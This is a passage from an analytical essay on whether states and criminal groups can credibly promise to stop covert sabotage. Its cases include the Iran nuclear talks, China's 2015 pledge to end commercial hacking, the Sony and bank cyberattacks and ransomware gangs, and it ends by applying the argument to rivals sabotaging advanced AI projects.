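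Washington and its partners did not force Iran to confess to its past weapons research, which they already knew about in detail. Sabotage may have helped reassure Iran about inspections. According to The New York Times, Stuxnet showed Iran's elite that the United States and Israel had deeply infiltrated the programme. Iran had less to fear from inspectors if its secrets were already known. This is an inference, since neither Pauly nor Sanger treats the sabotage as a source of reassurance.

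The years after 2018 are strong evidence that the promise mattered. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day when it made its concessions between 2013 and 2015. After leaving the agreement, the Trump administration restored sanctions and attached twelve demands to them. By 2020 exports had dropped below half a million barrels a day, but Iran had made no concessions.

Pauly considers two other explanations for the 2015 agreement. Iranians elected a more moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, and the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. He replies that the secret talks began a year before Rouhani's election, and that Iran had known since about 2006 that any deal would allow some enrichment. A more important limitation for the question of sabotage is that he relied on interviews with American and Israeli officials, some of whom said they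 couldn't discuss the intelligence agencies' role. Those officials would have known if anyone had given Iran a private assurance about sabotage.

Iran could also have accepted the agreement without any such assurance, because sanctions hurt it much more than sabotage did. Its economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014. With two punishments, the condition for complying becomes

c < (s_d − s_c) × S + (p_d − p_c) × H

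Here S is the harm from sanctions, and s_d and s_c are the chances of suffering it after defiance and after compliance. The last term is the sabotage term from earlier.

Suppose Iran would lose 5 units of value by complying, 10 from sanctions and 2 from sabotage. If it puts the chance of sanctions at 0.9 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance, complying reduces its expected loss from sanctions by 7, so it should accept even if it expects the same sabotage either way. But if it puts the chance of sanctions after compliance at 0.6, the reduction is only 3. If the chance of sabotage after defiance (p_d) is 0.8, even a fully credible promise to end the sabotage would add only 1.6, for a total of 4.6, which is less than the 5 Iran would lose by complying. A target that faces only sabotage has no sanctions relief to make up for the lack of such a promise.

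### Could Washington answer for Israel?

Israel took no part in the negotiations and could attack on its own. Between 2009 and 2012 its leaders debated whether to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. The Obama administration refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel needed to fly a thousand miles and hit Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. It told Israel about American plans for a strike so that Israel would feel able to leave the job to the United States. It also sent senior officials to Israel so often that a raid would probably have embarrassed one of them. By mid-2012 the danger of an Israeli attack had faded, and Pauly thinks it significant that Iran began serious talks only after that.

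Even Israeli air strikes may have been less likely than they looked. Israel's military and intelligence chiefs opposed an attack, so American pressure was not the only restraint. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes Israel's posture in those years as a war scare designed to strengthen its bargaining position with Washington. However, Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister at the time, later said that Israel had planned an attack.

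Pauly does not extend this account to sabotage and assassination, and most of the methods he describes would not work against them. Withholding tanker aircraft would not hinder an assassin, and American intelligence could not detect a few agents in Tehran by watching Israeli airbases on moonless nights. Visits by American officials would also be less of a restraint, because Israel could deny a car bomb, whereas an air raid during a visit would have been an open insult.

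Restraining the air force might even have made covert methods more attractive. Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad until early 2011, was one of the strongest opponents of an air strike. CBS News reported that Mossad was killing scientists during the same period.

Washington could still use political pressure, and it could stop its own share of the cyberattacks at any time. But it had never admitted to them, so it had no easy way to show Iran that they were over.

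Colin Kahl, who advised Vice President Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians "made no distinction between the US and Israel" and assumed that any Israeli attack would have American permission. Pauly suggests that this belief made Washington look more in control than it was. If attacks are deniable, the same belief can damage an American promise, because Iran would count each new killing as an American breach even if the White House had argued against it.

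Jake Sullivan, who took part in the secret talks, recalled that the Iranians asked for a promise that the United States would not attack and, he believed, for wording that would cover Israel too. On sabotage, the 2015 agreement made the more modest offer of training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites. The United States could offer that without admitting to sabotage or having to control Israel.

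### The Natanz explosion of April 2021

In July 2020 an explosion badly damaged a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and in November Fakhrizadeh was killed. Iran had been exceeding the nuclear agreement's limits for more than a year, and the Trump administration had no interest in protecting it. After taking office in January 2021, President Biden tried to revive the agreement through indirect talks in Vienna.

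On 11 April, just before a new round of those talks, another explosion destroyed the power supply at Natanz and damaged centrifuges underground. According to The Iran Primer, Iran's foreign minister told the United Nations that the attack would only strengthen Iran's determination and that Iran would replace the damaged machines with more advanced ones. Two days after the explosion, his deputy, Abbas Araghchi, announced 1,000 more centrifuges and enrichment to 60 per cent, the highest level Iran had attempted. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Rouhani called the decision "an answer to your evilness" and that Israel did not comment on the attack.

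Iran kept negotiating after the attack. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, overruled hard-liners who wanted to bring the negotiators home, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack*. The Algemeiner's *Iran Says 60% Enrichment Meant to Show Ability* (2021) reported the government's statement that it could quickly reverse the move to 60 per cent if the United States lifted sanctions. Iran therefore blamed Israel for the attack but used its response to press Washington for sanctions relief. It did not make the reversal depend on an end to sabotage, perhaps because it saw nobody who could offer one.

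The attackers may have wanted to disrupt the Vienna talks. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist, told the Monitor that Israel was trying to sabotage the negotiations, or at least to deprive Iran of leverage in them. Davenport, Masterson and Kim, of the Arms Control Association, also thought the attack might have been meant to derail the talks. If so, no concession Iran could have made in Vienna would have satisfied the attackers, because they didn't want a deal there.

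Takeyh wrote in *The Natanz Blackout* that outsiders couldn't tell how far the explosion had set the programme back, and that the only clear lesson was how easily enemies could infiltrate it. After the attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is only a short technical step from weapons grade. It had already reached 20 per cent and might have gone to 60 anyway, but the attack gave it an occasion to do so.

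The talks broke off in June 2021. Even then, two months after the sabotage at Natanz, the dispute was about sanctions. Pauly reports that the main remaining obstacle was Iran's request for a guarantee that no later US president would abandon the agreement as Trump had. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

### Open attacks during negotiations

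The United States and Iran started new talks, mediated by Oman, on 12 April 2025, as The Iran Primer's *Timeline* records. Israel had assured Washington that it would not strike unless the talks failed, according to Israeli officials cited in Axios' *Israel's attack on Iran mires years of Trump and Obama* (2025). Israel attacked on 13 June, before the talks had ended. The United States denied direct involvement, then bombed Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days.

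With this attack, open force replaced sabotage. The Israeli military announced that it had killed nuclear scientists, whereas a decade earlier Israel had refused to acknowledge such killings. The attack also undid whatever impression Washington had created in 2012 that it could control Israel. Either Israel had ignored the United States or the United States had stopped objecting, and in either case Iran had reason to distrust American promises.

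Cooperating with inspectors did not protect Iran from attack. Iran had just told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day of the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). After the war, Iran barred them from the bombed sites, which violated its safeguards agreement.

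Much the same happened the following year. On 24 February 2026, PBS's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* reported that talks were due in Geneva two days later, while the United States was assembling its largest regional force of ships and aircraft in decades. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, and an Israeli strike killed Khamenei. An offer can't prevent an attack if the coercer misunderstands it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, lacked the expertise for the job and misdescribed Iran's positions, which probably fed Trump's belief that Iran wasn't serious.

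Iran still worried about covert attacks. During the ceasefire talks that April, it asked the United States, through Pakistan and Qatar, to guarantee that Israel would not carry out covert operations against its delegation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026) reports that American officials also feared for Araghchi, by then foreign minister, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament. Israeli air strikes had already killed two other men involved in negotiations with Washington.

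The Americans asked other countries in the region to warn Iran. The warning may have persuaded Iran that Washington wanted the talks to succeed, but it also showed that Washington couldn't guarantee what Israel would do. Pakistani fighter jets escorted the delegation's plane to and from the Iranian border. On the way home, the plane made an emergency landing after Iranian security officials reported an Israeli threat to it, and the delegates drove the last eight hours to Tehran.

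In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. Axios' *READ* (2026) reproduces the text as an official read it to reporters. Each side promised not to start a war or military operation against the other, not to threaten or use force, and not to interfere in the other's internal affairs. The memorandum doesn't mention sabotage, assassination or cyberattacks, whereas the Nkomati Accord had counted sabotage as a use of force. The memorandum also declares an end to military operations by the two countries' "allies in the current war", although Israel did not sign it. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) questioned whether either government was returning to compliance with international law.

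Iranians remained suspicious after the deal was signed. An unexplained explosion shook Tehran a day after it was announced, and Iranians blamed Mossad (Al Bawaba, *Iranians accuse Mossad*, 2026). Within days, Iranian state television also accused Mossad of killing Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher who had died in Nice. The circumstances of his death were not public (Ben Ari, *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, 2026). Both accusations may be baseless. The memorandum called for a mechanism to monitor compliance, but a monitor could not easily rule on an event whose cause was unknown.

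The negotiators had 60 days to reach a final agreement and missed the 17 August deadline. In November Iran sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar but insisted that the United States first meet seven demands, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran holds firm on seven demands* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Sets Seven Conditions for Talks with US to End War* (2026) reported in September that the demands include an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen funds and the lifting of an American naval blockade.

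Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal. He defended the bombing and said he would do it again because "long term, it's the only answer". In early December Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). He wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Meanwhile the IAEA had noticed regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably keeps its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors still could not get in to count it.

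### A bargain or only a delay?

Perhaps Iran never had a way to stop the sabotage because the saboteurs wanted only delay and weren't offering a bargain. Lowy Institute's *Iran's nuclear power* says that the United States and Israel sabotaged the programme to buy time for sanctions to take effect. CBS News reports that the killings had a similar purpose and were also meant to deter educated Iranians from joining the programme. A young physicist could avoid that danger by choosing another career, but the government had no similar way to end the sabotage. Stuxnet disguised its damage as bad engineering, so at first it could not have conveyed a demand.

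The New York Times reports that many of Obama's aides thought sabotage had played a critical role in persuading Iran to give up much of its programme. They had an interest in thinking so, and Sanger adds that it may take years to establish how much it contributed. Even if they were right, the sabotage could have worked without a promise that it would stop. It made the programme slower and less secret, so Iran had less to lose by giving it up. The promise Iran relied on concerned the sanctions, much as in the model by Vićić and colleagues.

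The long pause in sabotage after the 2015 agreement does not show whether the saboteurs were offering Iran a bargain, because a saboteur who wanted only delay would also have stopped once Iran complied. Under the agreement, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out 98 per cent of its nuclear fuel. That delayed a bomb more than Stuxnet had, and it left much less to attack.

The periods when Iran was negotiating but still had most of its equipment are more useful evidence. Between November 2013 and July 2015, Iran stopped installing centrifuges and diluted its most enriched uranium, and no major attack became known. In April 2021, it was negotiating while its enrichment was still advancing, and saboteurs hit Natanz. Netanyahu led Israel both times, and both American presidents wanted the talks to succeed. The comparison suggests that freezing the programme protected Iran better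 than talks alone did, though there is only one case of each.

The two suspected saboteurs, the United States and Israel, also wanted different things. The Obama administration wanted an agreement that left Iran some enrichment, and Netanyahu's government fought that agreement, so probably no concession short of near-total dismantlement would have satisfied both. Until 2018 Iran had a believable way to end American sanctions. The most it could do about Israel was shrink the programme until an attack was no longer worth the risk to Israeli agents. Israel would have to see that the programme had shrunk, but since June 2025 Iran has kept out the inspectors who could confirm it.

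## Have states kept promises to stop what they denied doing?

South Africa broke the promise it made at Nkomati, and the 2015 nuclear agreement contained no promise to end the sabotage of Iran. China is a more hopeful example. In September 2015 it promised not to steal American companies' secrets by hacking, which it had always denied doing, and researchers then saw much less such hacking for about two years. They still disagree about how much the promise contributed to the decline.

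### A promise about theft that China denied

For years, American officials had accused China of hacking companies to help their Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with stealing secrets from firms such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. China denied being behind such theft (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

In 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, and that summer newspapers reported that he was ready to use them against China. Sanctions would have spoiled President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. China therefore sent Meng Jianzhu, a very senior Communist Party official, to negotiate, as Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*.

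Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (Morrison 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold regular talks and set up a hotline.

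The pledge bound both governments equally, and Obama said that his own did not spy for commercial gain, so China could sign without admitting that it did. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Xi's statement that China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets". Xi also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that the Chinese government not sponsor the hackers and that it act against those it learned of. The word "knowingly" gave Beijing an excuse for later intrusions, much like South Africa's story about private arms suppliers.

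The case differs from a sabotage campaign because the coercer was the United States, not the state doing the hacking. China's hackers stole secrets for their value, not to punish American companies for defying a demand. The case can therefore show whether a state will stop doing something it denies, but not whether it will spare a target that has given in.

Washington offered China little assurance. Obama said he might use sanctions against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", so even if China kept its promise, he could still have punished its companies for earlier thefts, though in practice he held off.

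### How far the hacking fell

The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The company identified 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries or territories. According to Segal and Laskai, FireEye's monthly count fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

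But the hacking continued. In the nine months after the pledge, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group was inside an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016, collecting data about navigation software. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or chemicals for them, though FireEye did not see them take anything.

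These intrusions don't prove that China broke its promise. Navigation software has military uses, and the pledge did not forbid spying for national security. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what counted as intent to help companies. If a pledge covered only some kinds of interference, a target of sabotage could also have trouble proving that it was broken.

FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, and some experts suspected that the hackers had become better at hiding. If its detection rate halved between 2013 and 2016, a fall in its count from 60 to 10 would mean that real intrusions fell by two-thirds rather than five-sixths. Better hiding could explain the whole fall only if the detection rate had dropped to a sixth of its 2013 level.

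The American government had published no counts of its own by 2019, according to Morrison. But in August 2018 Michael Moss, an American intelligence official, said that Chinese activity was still at "volumes significantly lower" than before the pledge. American intelligence agencies have sources that a private company lacks, so his statement makes it more likely that the fall was real.

### Did the pledge cause the fall?

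The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so most of it probably had other causes. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. FireEye attributed the longer decline to American pressure, public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's reforms of the armed forces. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes.

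The decline also started soon after the Justice Department charged the five PLA officers, so the timing fits American pressure about as well as it fits Xi's reforms. The pledge may still have helped keep the number of intrusions low after it fell, but nobody can observe what China would have done without the pledge.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argue in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that state-sponsored theft "never came close to ceasing". They say it seemed to slow down because hackers hid their tracks better and Xi suppressed unauthorised freelancing. If they are right about the freelancers, the case is encouraging in one respect, because it would mean that Beijing could restrain hackers it had never authorised, who might otherwise have undermined its promise.

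FireEye's evidence on state control is mixed. FireEye believed the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it saw no coordinated change in how they worked. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools throughout the decline. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but still used American servers while attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

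China had denied the hacking, so it could not take credit for reducing it. A private company announced the decline instead, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. The company could detect a trend because the hackers had many victims and it could see enough of them. A saboteur who attacks one or two projects leaves far fewer incidents to count.

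### How the restraint ended

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China was violating the agreement. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the Americans had "seen their behavior erode in the last year". But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

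By then, prosecutors had charged more Chinese hackers, including three employees of a security company called Boyusec. In December 2018 they charged two men with a twelve-year hacking campaign in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Goldsmith and Williams point out that several of the thefts described in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's pledge.

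Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. In the first, China never meant to give it up. It was already moving the work from the PLA's conspicuous hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and the agreement earned it diplomatic credit for a lull it needed anyway. In the second, China kept its promise while relations were good and broke it when they soured.

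To support the second explanation, they note that Chinese hackers attacked South-East Asia more in 2015 while they attacked the United States less. This suggests that diplomacy contributed to the US decline, since a general reorganisation should have slowed the hackers everywhere. FireEye did find a decline across the 25 other countries and territories it covered, taken together, but only two of them, the Philippines and Singapore, are in South-East Asia. The two findings are therefore compatible, and it remains unclear which explanation is right.

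The second explanation would also fit what is known about open coercion. The Trump administration began investigating Chinese trade practices in August 2017 and imposed tariffs the following year. It complained about stolen secrets, but also about the trade deficit, industrial policy and access to Chinese markets. These demands were entangled, so China would still have faced tariffs over the other complaints even if it had stopped hacking. Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese officials may have decided they had little to gain from honouring the agreement.

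China had meanwhile made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia. When American negotiators returned to the subject in 2018, Goldsmith and Williams asked what China could offer that would be more explicit or enforceable than what Xi had already said. China had broken that clear promise, so repeating it would add little.

### The Guardians of Peace

In 2015 China spoke in its own name and denied the hacking. A state that uses a front group also denies involvement, but the group claims responsibility for the attack under a false name and can say what would end it.

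In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace crippled Sony Pictures' computers and began publishing its files. On 8 December, the hackers demanded that the studio withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader, as Huddleston (2014) reported in *Self-described Sony hackers want studio to stop showing 'The Interview'*. A week later they threatened violence against cinemas and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The big cinema chains dropped the film, and Sony cancelled its Christmas release on 17 December, according to ABA Journal's *Sony Pictures cancels 'Interview' movie release, cites 'unprecedented criminal assault' by hackers*.

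The next day the group emailed Sony's executives to praise their "very wise" decision. Reuters (2014) quotes what the group promised in return: "We ensure the security of your data unless you make additional trouble." This was an explicit coercive assurance, which even coercers who act openly seldom give.

The assurance came with a larger demand that Sony prevent all distribution of the film, including on DVD or through piracy, according to Variety's *Report Sony hackers gloat over studio pulling plug on The Interview*. Sony could hardly promise that no pirate would get a copy, and the hackers alone would decide what counted as "trouble". They also reminded the studio that they still had its private data.

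On 19 December the American government formally accused North Korea, which denied responsibility. Sony then changed its mind and released the film online and in several hundred independent cinemas within a week of the email. Nobody attacked the cinemas, and no further large release of Sony's files under the group's name came to light.

The hackers' promise was therefore in force for only a few days, too short a time to show whether they would have kept it. The episode shows more about their threat, which Sony defied with little visible harm. North Korea may have held back because the United States had already blamed it for the hack, and any further attack would have looked like its work.

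### The attacks on American banks

Another front group went further and stopped its attacks for a while. In September 2012, hackers calling themselves the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began flooding American banks' websites with traffic so that customers could not use them. The group published manifestos in English and Arabic demanding that YouTube remove *Innocence of Muslims*, a video that mocked the Prophet Muhammad. American officials soon blamed the Iranian government, according to Tom's Guide, partly because the attacks seemed too powerful for activists. The attacks' power was weak evidence, since unrelated attackers later launched similarly powerful ones.

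In March 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies serving the Iranian government, including its Revolutionary Guards. The Department of Justice's *Seven Iranians Working for Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps-Affiliated Entities Charged* (2016) describes more than 176 days of cyberattacks. The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks* reports that the hackers disrupted 46 financial institutions, and that Iran's foreign ministry rejected the charges and complained that the Americans had supplied no documentary evidence.

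At the end of January 2013, after the most popular copy of the video disappeared from YouTube, the group announced it was suspending its attacks. It also wanted the other copies removed. They stayed online, and the group resumed its attacks in March.

The front group could therefore announce its pause and give a reason while Iran admitted nothing. Observers could conclude that whoever spoke for the group could also stop the attacks.

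But the published demand was probably not the main reason for the attacks. According to FCW's *DOJ indicts 7 Iranians for hacking U.S. dam, banks* (2016), American authorities say the attacks began around December 2011. The video appeared months later. It may have been a real reason for the escalation in September 2012, when it set off protests in many Muslim countries. But many American officials thought Iran was retaliating for economic sanctions and Stuxnet. If so, removing every copy of the video would have satisfied the group's demand without removing Iran's reason to attack.

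The banks were also the wrong party to coerce. Because they did not own YouTube and could not take the video down, nothing they did themselves would stop the attacks. The campaign petered out later in 2013 with copies of the video still online, so the group did not hold to its published condition.

### Criminals who need to be believed

The Guardians of Peace and the Qassam group were unknown before their campaigns, so their targets could not check how they had treated earlier targets. Ransomware gangs have more reason to protect their reputations, because future victims will want to know whether earlier ones got what they paid for.

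Suppose a gang expects 50 more victims and will demand a ransom of $1 million from each. Two in five will pay if the gang is known for keeping its word, but only one in five will if it is known for cheating. A reputation for cheating would therefore cost it $10 million. If the gang could make $500,000 by extorting a past victim again, it would lose far more than it gained if the cheating were certain to become known. But it would profit on average if the chance of discovery were below 5 per cent.

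The chance of discovering that the gang has broken its promise depends on what it promised. A victim who buys a key to unlock its files finds out almost at once whether the key works, but one who pays the gang to delete stolen files can't check whether it kept a copy.

When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of LockBit, one of the largest gangs, in February 2024, it found that the gang still had data from victims who had paid. LockBit had a valuable reputation to protect, but victims could not have discovered for themselves that it had broken its promise to delete their data. The finding shows only that the gang could still use the data, not that it did.

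In December 2024, hackers stole pupils' records from PowerSchool, an American school software company. The company paid them after receiving assurances that they would delete the data. In May 2025, an extortionist used data from the same theft to demand money from several school districts that used PowerSchool. It made little difference to the districts whether the original hackers had lied or someone else had obtained a copy.

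### What a lasting name can do for a denied promise

A state could copy the gangs' method by using one front group for many years and honouring its terms each time. The group could answer a target's questions, announce when it was stopping and point to earlier targets it had left alone. This would undo much of the damage that denial does to a promise's credibility, because the group could earn a reputation for restraint, even though the state could not.

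A front group that used one name long enough to earn trust might leave its sponsor with little deniability. FireEye explains that investigators identify hackers by accumulating evidence over time, such as the tools they reuse, their working hours and the language settings in their software. Each new operation under the same name would give investigators more of this evidence.

The state would also lose less than a gang if it ruined the name's reputation. A gang depends on ransoms, so it needs a steady supply of victims who believe its promises. A state has other income and perhaps only a few targets in a decade, and it can start again under a new name when it wants to break a promise. It can also keep its word under one name while attacking under another. If Segal and Laskai's first explanation is right, China did something similar when it moved commercial hacking from the army to the Ministry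 of State Security.

A gang's demand is also easier to satisfy. Once a victim has paid, the gang gains nothing by hurting it further unless doing so brings another payment. A saboteur that gains from delaying its target would have to give up that gain to protect its front group's reputation, and would do so only if future targets' trust was worth more.

Even a front group's good reputation is mainly evidence of conduct its targets can see. Targets can tell whether obvious attacks have stopped, but they cannot easily tell whether the attackers still have access to their computers, just as LockBit's victims could not easily tell whether the gang had deleted their files. A front group could therefore build a reputation for pausing attacks while remaining ready to resume them against every target it had released.

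## Would a rival stop sabotaging an AI project, and could the developer tell?

The states most likely to sabotage an advanced AI project are building AI themselves, so they gain from slowing a competitor even when they no longer see it as a threat. That gives them a reason to break a promise to stop. Israel, by contrast, wanted to stop Iran enriching uranium but was not competing with Iran to enrich more. The developer would also have trouble detecting continued sabotage, because large AI training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

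### What delay is worth to a competitor

Suppose a month's delay to the project is worth 10 units to the saboteur while the developer is pursuing superintelligence, and 4 once the developer has retreated to ordinary commercial AI. If the sabotage uses 2 units of resources a month, the saboteur still gains 2 a month by continuing after that retreat. It will stop only if continuing puts something else at risk. Suppose the bargain is worth 60 units to the saboteur and would collapse if the developer discovered the cheating. Stopping is then better if the chance of discovery is above about 3 per cent a month. So a rival's willingness to stop depends partly on whether the developer could tell.

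Karl Mueller, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote a chapter on attacks against AI development in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that some ways of attacking AI projects need very little investment, and that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack even if it will probably fail. He also thinks that even a state already in the lead might attack to preserve its advantage.

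Players in tabletop exercises have behaved this way. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes two exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept working at a slower pace, and the situation was stable. Abecassis admits that the sample is limited, and players in a game don't have to live with the consequences of exposure.

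Not every rival gains from delay. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may be content to let American companies reach the most advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would delay research they hoped to steal. A state may also sabotage a project because it fears that the developer will lose control of its system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, says that even a developer's allies could have that fear. A saboteur with only this motive would have much less reason to continue once the developer gave up the dangerous work. But the developer can't observe the motive, and a government may well want both safety and a lead.

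### A demand with no clear end

MAIM's demand amounts to "do not seek dominance", and it is hard to say when a developer has met it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between countries' capabilities is what counts. A developer could therefore stop complying without doing anything new, because its rival's programme had suffered a setback and the gap had widened.

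In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a government can't decide when to attack because a developer approaches superintelligence in steps so small that none of them obviously justifies an attack. A developer that wants to comply has a similar difficulty, since it can't tell how many steps back would be enough.

A developer might also break its side of the bargain by accident. Abecassis argues that a model unusually good at programming will probably also be useful for AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be at a particular task, and refining a finished model can give it abilities they did not foresee.

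Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

It is less clear when a project is approaching that case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent evaluator, had a high level of access, but much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A foreign intelligence agency would presumably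 have less evidence. It would not learn much from the published report either, because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be useful without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce inexact standards, such as laws that require "reasonable" conduct. States could clarify their positions through continuing talks, and if those failed, early acts of sabotage would show that a developer had crossed a line.

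This is a good defence of the threat, but it doesn't carry over to the promise. A country that leaves the American grid alone knows it is complying, but a company already working on advanced AI can't know whether it is complying unless somebody tells it what it may keep doing. If the saboteur explains this only after the company has given something up, the explanation will look like a new demand, like the second mile in Schelling's example.

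Developers have started to suggest measures that could make a demand more exact. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He noted that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models considerably more capable.

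Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. A government could tie a demand to measures like these. But Anthropic says they are meant to inform the public, and a company would have a strong reason to distort the figures if a foreign government were using them to decide whether to attack.

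### What idle data centres prove

A developer that wanted to show it had given in could switch off its data centres, which are too large and hot to hide easily. Iran did something comparable in 2015 when it removed two-thirds of its centrifuges. But uranium enrichment stops when the centrifuges stop, whereas AI research can advance while the data centres are idle.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high, even though anyone could buy the products.

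Suppose the developer switches off 80 per cent of its data centres as a concession, and better algorithms then cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After two years it needs only a ninth of the chips it needed at the start, so the remaining fifth of its data centres would be more than enough to train the model it had agreed not to build.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, draw a similar conclusion about MAIM as a whole. They expect deterrence to slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently, because improvements in algorithms and hardware don't depend on gathering chips in particular places. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than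 leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms.

Arnold worries that a government watching only chips, computing and data centres might miss a real breakthrough, or attack a harmless project such as a national cloud service. Both errors would weaken a promise to stop sabotage. A saboteur that feared a hidden breakthrough would have a reason to continue even after the developer had shut down its data centres, perhaps by targeting its software or staff. A developer that had kept its side of the bargain might still be attacked because its new servers looked suspicious.

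Idle data centres are still some evidence of a slowdown, since Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithms account for around 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress, but notes that researchers need computing power for the experiments that produce those algorithms. Switching off data centres would therefore slow research as well as training. A rival could reasonably believe that the developer had slowed down, but would not know how far the developer would get in the next two years.

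### Chip controls and other saboteurs

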